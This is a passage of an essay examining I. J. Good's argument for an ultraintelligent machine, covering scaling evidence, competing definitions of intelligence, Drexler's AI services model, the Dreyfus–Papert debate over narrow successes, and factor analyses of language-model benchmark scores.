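About one person in 120 has an IQ of 136 or higher. Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain Volume and Intelligence*, found a correlation nearer 0.4 in studies that used the best tests, which would raise the figure to 160, an IQ that some living people also have. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, and a correlation does not show that extra volume causes extra intelligence. Still, it does not support the idea that doubling produces a machine far more intelligent than any person.

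Comparing species supports Good's argument better. In the IBM lecture he remarked that the chimpanzee has almost as many cortical neurons as a human. If true, this would have weakened his argument, because it would suggest that the number of neurons matters little. By modern counts, though, the chimpanzee has fewer than half as many, so somewhat more than a doubling separates an animal that uses twigs as tools from one that builds computers. But people also have language and many thousands of years of accumulated culture, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to neurons.

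AI developers have come closer to a direct test by repeatedly spending more on similar designs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, doubling about every nine and a half months. Models improved a great deal over these years, but this took many doublings in cost, and better designs and data also contributed.

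Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of compute more precisely in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Doubling the compute therefore reduces the loss by about 3%, and ten doublings, or about a thousand times the compute, reduce it by about 29%. Nobody knows how to convert loss into intelligence, and a small fall might matter a lot. But these results show a gradual improvement, with no sign that any particular doubling is special.

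The distance from a competent human to the best human can evidently be long in one activity and short in another. In chess, a program called Mac Hack was playing tournament games against amateurs in 1967, but no program beat the world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997, with vastly more computing power. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, five months later. Good's machine has to cover that distance in every activity, so the slowest activities would determine its cost, and "double the cost" looks too low.

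### What counts as surpassing people

People need a measure of intelligence to tell when a machine has gone from solving many problems to surpassing people at all of them. IQ is unsuitable because it compares a person with a group of people. Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others, and that the comparison group would keep changing as technology advanced.

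A hypothetical system, Quill, helps show what the alternatives measure. It proves theorems and writes software better than any living person. It sees, hears and reasons as well as an educated adult, and does most other desk work as well as a typical professional. But it forgets everything when a session ends, and its developers needed millions of examples to teach it each skill.

In *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, a paper from the early 1960s, Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation described intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions, so that a machine can be ahead of people along some of them and behind along others. He would not have given Quill an overall score. His view is close to Good's activity-by-activity comparison, and under it a gain in algebra does not cancel a loss in memory. It also means that most pairs of systems cannot be ranked, because a machine is clearly ahead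 only if it leads in every dimension.

Legg and Hutter went the other way and proposed a single number for any system whatever. Their informal definition of intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ), summed over all μ in *E*.

The terms are easier than they look:

- π is the agent, which may be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
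- μ is one environment, meaning a rule that determines what the agent observes and how much reward it gets. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward for being right. Guessing "one" every time succeeds half the time, and no other guess does as well.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
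- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row has a short description, because a program can simply repeat "0". A long random string has none.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30.

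The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the facts. Almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, but Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits those four numbers and continues with 58. Intelligence tests reward the simpler guess, and Legg and Hutter's formula does the same on average. Good made a similar point in 1958, when he wrote that an automaton must tend to strengthen the circuits that correspond to simple hypotheses.

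This measure mainly rewards breadth. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Intelligence in this sense also has an upper limit of 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1, and so does the reward in each environment. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no real computer can run it exactly. The formula does not show how far below the limit people are.

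No computer can calculate *K* exactly either, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes a practical test hard to build. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter argue that changing the language adds only a small constant to any program's length. But the constant is in the exponent, so ten extra bits would divide an environment's weight by 1,024. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If simple environments are not more common than complex ones, an agent could score highly and still do badly in the world it actually meets.

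In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) objected to measuring intelligence by skill. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can produce almost any level of skill at a known task, so a high score may reflect their efforts more than the system's intelligence. He instead defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it can handle more unfamiliar tasks with less experience and less built-in knowledge. Good had touched on this idea in the IBM lecture when he described learning "of type II", in which a system improves its own method of learning.

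Chollet's definition deals well with a system that has only memorized the answers, but it fits Good's argument less well. An inefficient learner that had already acquired superhuman skill at designing machines could still design better ones. The counter-argument is that every new design is a task with few past examples, so an inefficient learner would soon get stuck.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates breadth and level separately, in a grid with one column for narrow systems and one for general systems. The rows run from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to "superhuman", better than everyone. A general system has to reach the level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The grid has a sensible place for both a chess program and a chat assistant.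 A superhuman general system comes close to Good's machine, but it only has to beat people on most tasks, where Good required all, and it can qualify by beating them slightly.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult as the standard and take their list of ten abilities from the psychology of human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out bodily skills. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they drop six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen. The omission matters little here, because Good asked only that a machine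 surpass people at intellectual activities.

On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 scored 27% and its GPT-5 of 2025 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and scored 7% in reasoning, where GPT-4 scored zero. A third of the gain came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 also scored zero. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which the test checks with questions such as what the user discussed with a colleague yesterday.

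The list of abilities may miss some that nearly everyone has to the same degree, because psychologists derived it mostly by studying how people's test scores differ. A machine might lack such an ability and lose few marks. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the abilities equally, in order to reward breadth.

These definitions give quite different verdicts on Quill.

| Definition | Verdict on Quill | Main reason |
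|---|---|---|
| Good | Not ultraintelligent | It surpasses people at only two activities |
| Armer | No overall ranking | It is ahead in some dimensions and behind in others |
| Legg and Hutter | Unknown, possibly below a human | Even simple environments can reward an agent for remembering what worked, and theorem proving adds little |
| Chollet | Low | It needs millions of examples to learn a skill |
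| Morris and colleagues | "Competent" general system, or only "emerging" | It does most desk work at a typical professional's level but learns badly |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 90% of AGI | It has full marks for everything except long-term memory storage |

A score of 100% would only make Quill equal to an educated adult, so 90% doesn't mean it is nine-tenths of the way to Good's machine. Each ability counts for at most 10%, so Quill's superhuman mathematics earns nothing extra. The missing 10% might also matter far more in practice than its share of the score, since a worker who forgets everything overnight cannot easily run a year-long research project. But Quill already writes software better than anyone, and for designing better machines that might matter more than all its weaknesses.

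### Many tools instead of one machine

All these definitions apply to one system at a time. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could surpass people at every task without any single system doing so. In his model, *Comprehensive AI Services*, developers automate one task after another. One service translates, another designs circuits, and another checks the designs for faults. Each does a limited job with limited resources and delivers its result. Developing new services is also a task, so developers eventually automate that too. When a new need arises, people order a new service to meet it, and the collection can cover every task at a superhuman level.

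People discussing superintelligence often miss Drexler's distinction between being able to learn a skill and having it. A surgeon does not need to be able to become a pilot, and a company that wants good translations has no obvious reason to pay for a system that can also plan a military campaign. Drexler thought that AI could improve through the whole process of research and development, without any machine rewriting itself, and that people could keep control by deciding which services to develop and how to combine them.

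The main reply is that competition would favour a single agent, a system that pursues a goal over time and chooses its own actions. Gwern Branwen had already argued this in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An agent can act without waiting for a person to approve each step, which makes it more useful in fast work such as trading. It can also choose which data to study and which calculations to run, so it may learn better than a system that only answers questions. Some jobs are also hard to divide. When someone runs a company for five years, their decisions about staff depend on their decisions about products, and separate services would lose information each time one passed the work to another.

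Drexler can answer that some services will specialize in planning and coordination. That weakens the objection, but it also weakens his contrast with a single machine. If the services share a memory, pass results to each other quickly and follow a common plan, they begin to look like one large agent. Good considered the same question in 1962, when he wrote that if machines communicated tightly enough, "it would be a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

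Whether people still choose the goals and approve the important steps is a question of fact, not definition. Developers face commercial pressure to remove slow human approvals, so Drexler's model seems more convincing as a description of what they could build than as a forecast of what they will keep. The model does show that Good's definition is stricter than his argument needs. If some of the services can design better AI systems than people can, steps 3 and 4 could go ahead even if no single machine surpasses people at everything.

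## Whether narrow successes are steps toward general intelligence

Machines have beaten people at one activity after another, and each time somebody has described the result as a step toward general intelligence. Whether chess programs and the like lie on the path to the machine in step 1 of Good's argument depends partly on what "a step toward" means. It could mean any of these:

- *Same system*: the program that won at chess can go on to do other work if its developers enlarge it or train it further.
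- *Same method*: the program itself goes no further, but developers can use the way they built it to build programs for other tasks, and eventually a general one.
- *Evidence*: perhaps nothing carries over, but the success makes it more probable that people will build a general machine.

### The tree and the moon

The objection began with machine translation. In 1954 researchers had a working mechanical dictionary, and many of them thought a full translation system was close. Ten years later, after the American government had spent about 16 million dollars, nobody had one. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem himself, explained that researchers had solved many problems quickly because those were the easy ones, and that the "few" left were very hard.

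In 1966 Bar-Hillel extended this complaint to AI in general. He wrote that people who get a computer to do something for the first time tend to believe that only technical work remains. But he argued that getting a computer to do something a little is a much smaller step than getting it from there to do it well. He was criticizing an inference about a single task, and he assumed only that the easy parts usually come first.

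The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied the idea to intelligence as a whole. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, he found the same pattern of early success and later disappointment in game playing, problem solving and translation. One of his examples was the geometry program whose proof about isosceles triangles Good had admired. In 1960 its author, Herbert Gelernter, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but three years later none had done so.

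A well-known collection of AI papers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress toward a flight to the moon. The climber is a few metres closer, but the tree ends, and skill at climbing does not help anyone build a rocket. Dreyfus contrasted this with approaching the speed of light, where each gain takes more energy than the last but the path is continuous. More money and larger computers will keep producing some progress if AI is like approaching the speed of light, but not if it is like climbing the tree.

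Dreyfus later said that Bar-Hillel had been too generous, because nobody can call something even an easy first step without a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal. His example was STUDENT, a 1960s program that solved algebra problems written in English. It cut sentences at words such as "times" and "equals" and turned the pieces into equations. Its author, Daniel Bobrow, called it a first step toward communicating with computers in natural language. But the program treated "the number of times I went to the movies" as a multiplication. The method worked because every sentence in an algebra problem contributes to an equation, which is not true of the sentences in a letter or a conversation.

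### Where Dreyfus put the boundary

In 1965 Dreyfus also made the much stronger claim that digital computers were already close to the limit of what they could do, and he tried to explain why.

Dreyfus's best example is a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that a rook is undefended, and only then starts to work through moves and replies. People consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so he can't have found the rook by checking every possibility. Dreyfus concluded that a player is dimly aware of the whole board, and that this awareness draws his attention to the promising part. Programs could only work through moves one by one. He argued that people also have special ways of picking out what is essential in a problem and coping with ambiguity, and that programmers could not reproduce any of these abilities on a digital computer.

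He then divided intelligent activity into four areas. Computers could handle rote association and simple formal problems, including checkers (draughts), but not everyday language and behaviour, or formal problems as complex as chess. He compared researchers who hoped to progress from the first two areas to the other two with alchemists, who kept trying for centuries to turn lead into gold because they had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt.

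Early successes don't show that progress will continue, because it might stop, but claiming that it will soon stop requires evidence of an actual obstacle. Dreyfus's main evidence was that progress had stalled. His own objection to reasoning from early successes applies here too, since a few early failures don't show that a method will fail to reach its goal. He later conceded something close to this in a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, agreeing that a list of AI's failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible.

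### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, attacked the stronger claim in a long and very rude memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a single collection of early papers, so it was hardly surprising that Dreyfus saw early success followed by stagnation. Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Richard Greenblatt's program, Mac Hack, which beat him easily. Dreyfus answered that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting what later ones could do. Papert replied that if so, the remark was no evidence of a boundary.

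Papert's best argument concerns the line between checkers and chess. Dreyfus had put the two games on opposite sides of it because, he said, a checkers program can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. Papert showed that this was impossible. A checkers position offers about 7 legal moves on average, so looking twenty moves ahead means examining

7^20 ≈ 8 × 10^16 sequences.

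Searching every sequence at a million a second would take about 2,500 years for a single move. Chess, with about 30 legal moves per position, would take far longer, but a program has to ignore most of the possibilities in either game. The games differ only in degree, so Dreyfus had no reason to put a boundary between them.

Papert also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Computer capacity did grow by far more than that, and a program beat the world chess champion in 1997. Herbert Simon, co-author of the General Problem Solver, had predicted in 1957 that this would happen within ten years, so it came thirty years late. Dreyfus was right to doubt the forecast, but he was wrong about what was holding the programs back.

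Papert agreed that a program that does only one thing well is not intelligent, however well it does it, and he did not defend the same-system reading. He thought intelligence comes from having a great deal of knowledge and ways of using it. He concluded that an intelligent system would have to be very large, and that small experiments by one programmer could not show much about whether such a system was possible.

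### What is easy for people

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had about a billion years to get good at seeing and moving, so people do both without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning evolved more recently, and people are bad at it.

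A machine's success at a hard task is weak evidence that it can do an easy one. An adult who plays chess well can also recognize a chair, but a chess program can't. Moravec thought machines would eventually manage the easy tasks too, and in *Mind Children* (1988) he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

Good's ladder from lizard to Newton also placed most of the difficulty on the lowest rungs. But developers have built machines that write essays and prove theorems without first building one that can move about like a lizard. This fits poorly with the path Good described, but it is consistent with his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which covers only intellectual activities.

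Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, brought these arguments together in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions, the first of which is that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She notes that people had hailed Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 in turn as a first step of some kind. She also quotes Dreyfus's later description of the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop where she presented the same ideas, describes the inference she rejects as the idea that progress in one domain is ultimately progress toward general AI.

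Mitchell also explains why a success may be narrower than it looks. A system that learns from examples may pick up *shortcuts*, which are patterns in the data that lead to correct answers for the wrong reasons. If most of the photographs of cows in a training set show grass, a program could score well by detecting grass, but it would then fail on a cow at the beach. The names of tests can also make a success look broader than it is. By 2021, machines had beaten the human score on tests with "reading comprehension" in their names, and news outlets ran headlines saying that computers read better than people. Mitchell argues that the machines had beaten people only on those particular questions.

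Mitchell, like Dreyfus, sees common sense as the main obstacle. Some of her examples have dated quickly. She listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and pointed out that self-driving cars had not arrived in 2020 as promised. Chat assistants now hold conversations with millions of people, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. Neither came from extending a chess program, so her point about the continuum still holds. But the examples show how hard it is to infer a lasting obstacle from what machines cannot do yet.

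### Methods that keep working

The best-known case for continuity concerns methods. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". Richard Sutton is a founder of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He describes the same pattern in several fields. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program, which helps at first. Then progress slows, while computing gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it performs better.

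In chess, the simpler method was to search enormous numbers of moves. In Go, it was search combined with learning from games the program played against itself. In the 1970s, speech recognition methods that relied on built-in facts about words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. In vision, programs that looked for edges and other hand-chosen features gave way to neural networks that learn their own features. Sutton concludes that developers should build in only the ability to search and learn, because the world's contents are too complicated for them to write down.

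This supports the same-method reading. It also explains why STUDENT did not lead to more general programs, since its success came from what Bobrow knew about algebra problems. But "search and learning" covers so many techniques that we should expect successful programs to use them. Sutton's examples are also tasks where a developer can easily check whether the program has succeeded. A program can improve by playing a million games of Go, but someone learning to run a hospital or choose a research problem gets slow and unclear feedback.

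For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a single neural network to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. The network could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples, although nobody had built a separate program for any of these tasks. Its performance was uneven. For example, it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly and got about 80% of three-digit sums right, but only about 10% of five-digit ones.

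Predicting text well requires a wide range of abilities, despite sounding like a narrow task, because the text covers nearly everything people write about. Continuing "The capital of Peru is" takes geography, and continuing the last page of a detective story may take some reasoning about who did it. Dreyfus had objected that skills cannot be added one at a time, because each depends on an understanding of the rest of human life. GPT-3's developers did not add them that way. GPT-3 is therefore a good example of a single method that produces many abilities together, rather than of a narrow success that grew into a general one.

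Dreyfus himself had seen that learning changed the argument. In a later work, he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, welcomed neural networks because the builder supplies examples and the network organizes itself, without rules from a theory of the task. They thought this approach avoided the assumptions they had criticized in earlier AI. Hubert Dreyfus was wrong in 1965 to expect that only a completely different sort of machine would do, since today's networks run on digital computers, but his doubts about writing intelligence down as rules have held up much better.

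### What carried over

The history of these successes makes it possible to check what each one contributed to other tasks.

Deep Blue won its match against the champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 200 million positions a second. IBM then retired it without using it for anything else. Its search method worked in checkers and some other games, but not in Go, where there are far more legal moves and it is much harder to tell who is winning. Deep Blue also evaluated positions using thousands of features that its builders had chosen, partly with the help of grandmasters, so even its method was less general than Sutton's account suggests.

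*Watson*, also from IBM, is the clearest case of a narrow success that led no further. It beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. This looked more promising because the questions were in ordinary English and covered every subject. IBM tried to turn it into an adviser for doctors, and one of its executives claimed that it could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. A leading cancer hospital in Texas spent about $62 million on the project and then shelved it. In 2022 IBM sold most of its Watson health business. A quiz question has a short answer that is usually written down somewhere, but choosing a treatment means weighing incomplete records and uncertain evidence.

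AlphaGo had a much better record as a step toward more general systems. DeepMind first trained it on human games and then had it play against itself. AlphaZero, announced in 2017, used the same learning method without the human games. It started with only the rules and reached a superhuman level in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In 2019 MuZero did as well in those games without using the rules to plan ahead, because it learned to predict the consequences of its moves. It also mastered dozens of Atari video games, and DeepMind later used it to compress online videos. The method clearly extended to new tasks, but DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and the one that played chess could not play Go. All these tasks also have a clear score and are very easy to practice repeatedly.

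The transformer is a less famous case and perhaps the strongest evidence for continuity. Researchers at Google introduced this neural network design in 2017 and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. It proved suitable for almost any kind of text and worked better as developers made it larger. GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers. Research on translation, the task that prompted Bar-Hillel's warning, therefore produced the design behind today's general-purpose tools. But this happened sixty years after the mechanical dictionary and through a completely different method, so nobody in 1954 could have known which translation research would matter.

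The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for school students, allows a comparison between specialized and general systems. In 2024 DeepMind tested two specialized systems on that year's problems. AlphaProof used AlphaZero's learning method to find proofs in a formal language that software can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get nine hours in all.

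A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the students' time limit. Official markers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its own. The models had some special preparation; Google, for instance, gave its model a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. Still, they were versions of the systems that also write letters and computer programs.

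At the Olympiad, general systems overtook the narrow ones rather than growing out of them. But the two approaches share an important technique. Developers had begun to train language models by having them attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforcing what worked, much as AlphaZero learned from winning and losing. The technique spread from games to mathematics and then to language models, though no game-playing system itself became a language model.

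### How much a success should count

The first-step argument shows that a system that succeeds at a narrow task does not, as a rule, develop into a general one. Deep Blue and Watson clearly did not, and even AlphaZero needed new training for every game. Language models are an exception because one system does many tasks, but they were broad from the start.

This argument weakens the same-method reading less. A method may extend a long way, as AlphaGo's did, or hardly at all, as STUDENT's did. The argument shows that people need a reason beyond the first success to expect the next extension. Sometimes they have one, as AlphaZero's developers did when they could expect it to work for shogi because shogi also has exact rules and a clear winner. Running a hospital has neither, so the same reasoning does not apply to it.

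The evidence reading survives, although the evidence may be very weak. Good had a precise way to deal with this question. He and Turing had measured the strength of evidence at Bletchley Park, and Good developed the idea throughout his career. What matters is how much more probable the success would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. This ratio, the *Bayes factor*, multiplies the odds:

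new odds = old odds × P(success if true) / P(success if false).

Suppose someone gives a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that present methods will lead to general intelligence. They think a machine had a 90% chance of winning at chess if the hypothesis is true and an 80% chance if it is false, since fast search might be enough to win either way. The win multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which raises the probability only to about 11%. Now suppose one system does well at many tasks for which nobody prepared it, and they think this had an 80% chance if the hypothesis is true but only a 20% chance if it is false. That success multiplies the original odds by 4, which raises the probability from 10% to about 31%.

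These numbers are invented, but they show what the dispute is about. The factor for climbing a tree is almost exactly 1, because people can climb trees whether or not trees lead to the moon. Ten successes like the one at chess would raise the probability from 10% to about 27% if each were independent evidence, but successes rarely are. For example, AlphaZero's success at shogi was hardly surprising once it had mastered chess and Go.

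### Current positions

The disagreement today is mostly about language models. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that pursues a different approach. In January 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that language models are a dead end as a route to superintelligence. He wants systems to learn *world models*, largely from video and other sensory data. These models predict how a situation will change and what an action would do to it.

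His argument resembles Moravec's. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain roughly two million bytes a second. This comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes,

which is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. LeCun concludes that text alone leaves out most of what people learn about the world. An obvious reply is that children who are born blind receive far less data and still become intelligent, so the number of bytes may not matter very much. Many language models now learn from images and video as well.

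The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks need to work together with explicit rules and symbols. In 2025 he pointed out that language models could recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves, which he took as a sign that they had no reliable model of the game. This is a fair objection to the same-system reading. But it concerns particular models at a particular time, so as evidence of a permanent limit it has the same weakness Papert found in Dreyfus's argument.

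Mitchell's position has stayed close to her 2021 paper. She and her colleagues reported in 2025 that some models matched people's accuracy on a set of abstract puzzles, but explained their answers by superficial features of the examples more often than people did. She takes this as a reason to examine how a system reaches its answers before calling it general.

Sutton is the most surprising sceptic, since people often cite his essay in favour of language models. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he objected that these models mostly learn to imitate human writing and do not learn continually from the results of their own actions. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. If he is right, language models could be another case of researchers relying on human knowledge.

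The heads of the largest AI companies are more confident. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that his company knew how to build AGI as people had usually understood the term. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields might be only one or two years away, though it could take much longer. His main evidence was that models had improved steadily for about a decade as developers used more compute and data. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind takes a position in between, saying that one or two more breakthroughs may be necessary. All three run companies that need investors to believe in rapid progress, but they also see unreleased models before outsiders do.

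A long record of steady improvement across many tasks is much better evidence of progress toward general intelligence than a victory at chess. It still does not rule out a later obstacle, so Amodei's forecast depends on the premise that the same methods will supply whatever is missing. LeCun and Sutton reject that premise, but both think machines can reach general intelligence and are trying to build systems that will. They dispute which path leads to the machine in step 1 and how long it will take.

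## What tests of current models show about generality

Amodei bases his forecast on about a decade of steady improvement across many tasks. That record would look much the same whether developers had improved one broad ability or trained each skill separately. If the progress is general, scores on different kinds of tasks should rise together, training on one task should help with others, and models should be able to handle tasks unlike any they have seen.

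### Scores that rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He developed *factor analysis* to find how few underlying quantities could account for such a pattern. Researchers now apply it to AI models' scores on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

A small invented example shows the idea.

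| Model | Algebra | History | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Birch | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Cedar | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Damson | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 |

The average on each test is 50. The squared distances of the twelve scores from 50 add up to 3,800. If each model's three scores are replaced by its own average, the squared distances add up to 3,000. One number per model therefore accounts for

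3,000 / 3,800 = 79% of the variation.

The rest of the variation is specific to particular tests, such as Birch being better at history than at algebra. *Principal component analysis*, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted average that accounts for the most variation. Here the best weights raise the share only to about 80%. With three unrelated tests and many models, one number would still account for about a third of the variation, so the percentage means little unless you know the number of tests.

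Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics, after removing near-copies from an initial set of 3,862 models. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% for people.

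Models look more uniform than people in these figures, but the tests they took were also more alike than those given to people. Several tested factual knowledge and correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, and none tested spatial ability. A statistical model with only one factor fitted the data badly, so Ilić and Gignac added a second factor for knowledge and reading. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned from its training data.

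A strong general factor also does not mean a high level of ability, since psychologists have found one in dogs. Factor analysis cannot detect an ability that every model lacks, because a test on which they all score zero produces no variation. For example, an analysis of GPT-4 and GPT-5 would miss their shared failure to store new long-term memories.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has applied similar methods to newer models and more varied tests, and found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Some of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so scores on different tests correlate even if current models would rank differently on each.

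Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the same kind of data. The first component captures about half the variation. This is lower than Ilić and Gignac's figure, but the tests are much more varied and include video questions and programming projects as well as examinations. Only one other component is even borderline significant.

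The strong first component is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because weak models all score near 0% and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI solved this by linking benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*. The expected score is

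1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the score rises toward 100% as ability increases. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, and Epoch AI's September 2026 page lists GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, at 167. The index's units are arbitrary, so this does not make GPT-6 Astra 11% more intelligent. The index also assumes that ability has a single dimension, so a rising score is not separate evidence that the dimension exists.

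### What else could produce the pattern

Larger models tend to do better on every test, so the general factor could be little more than a measure of model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tested this with 19 reasoning tasks. He estimated how well each model should do given its number of *parameters*, the values adjusted during training, and subtracted that estimate from its scores. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the correlation, but most of it remains.

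Kearns also reports that his preferred statistical model replaces one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks share, with two that explain 41% and 36%. He attributes the split to treating size separately, but it also appears when he leaves size out and only rescales the scores to allow for floors and ceilings. The number of factors evidently depends a good deal on how the analyst handles the scores.

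Even if model size fully explained the test results, that would not be evidence against general progress. A developer who could improve nearly every ability by building a larger network would have what Good expected money to buy. The objection is stronger against the idea that models contain one central faculty of intelligence.

Shared training data is harder to rule out. Developers train most language models on much the same internet text, which covers law, medicine and history, so a model that has absorbed more of it will do better on tests of all three. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) lists shared data and developers' habit of tuning models to well-known benchmarks among the possible causes.

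He also recalls an old objection to Spearman by Godfrey Thomson, who showed that overlap between tests can produce a general factor without any general ability. If there are thousands of small, unrelated skills and each test uses a random half of them, any two tests have half their skills in common. Their scores then correlate at 0.5, which is about the correlation found between human intelligence tests.

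Krakauer's own results suggest the pattern may be weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. But the later group contains only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

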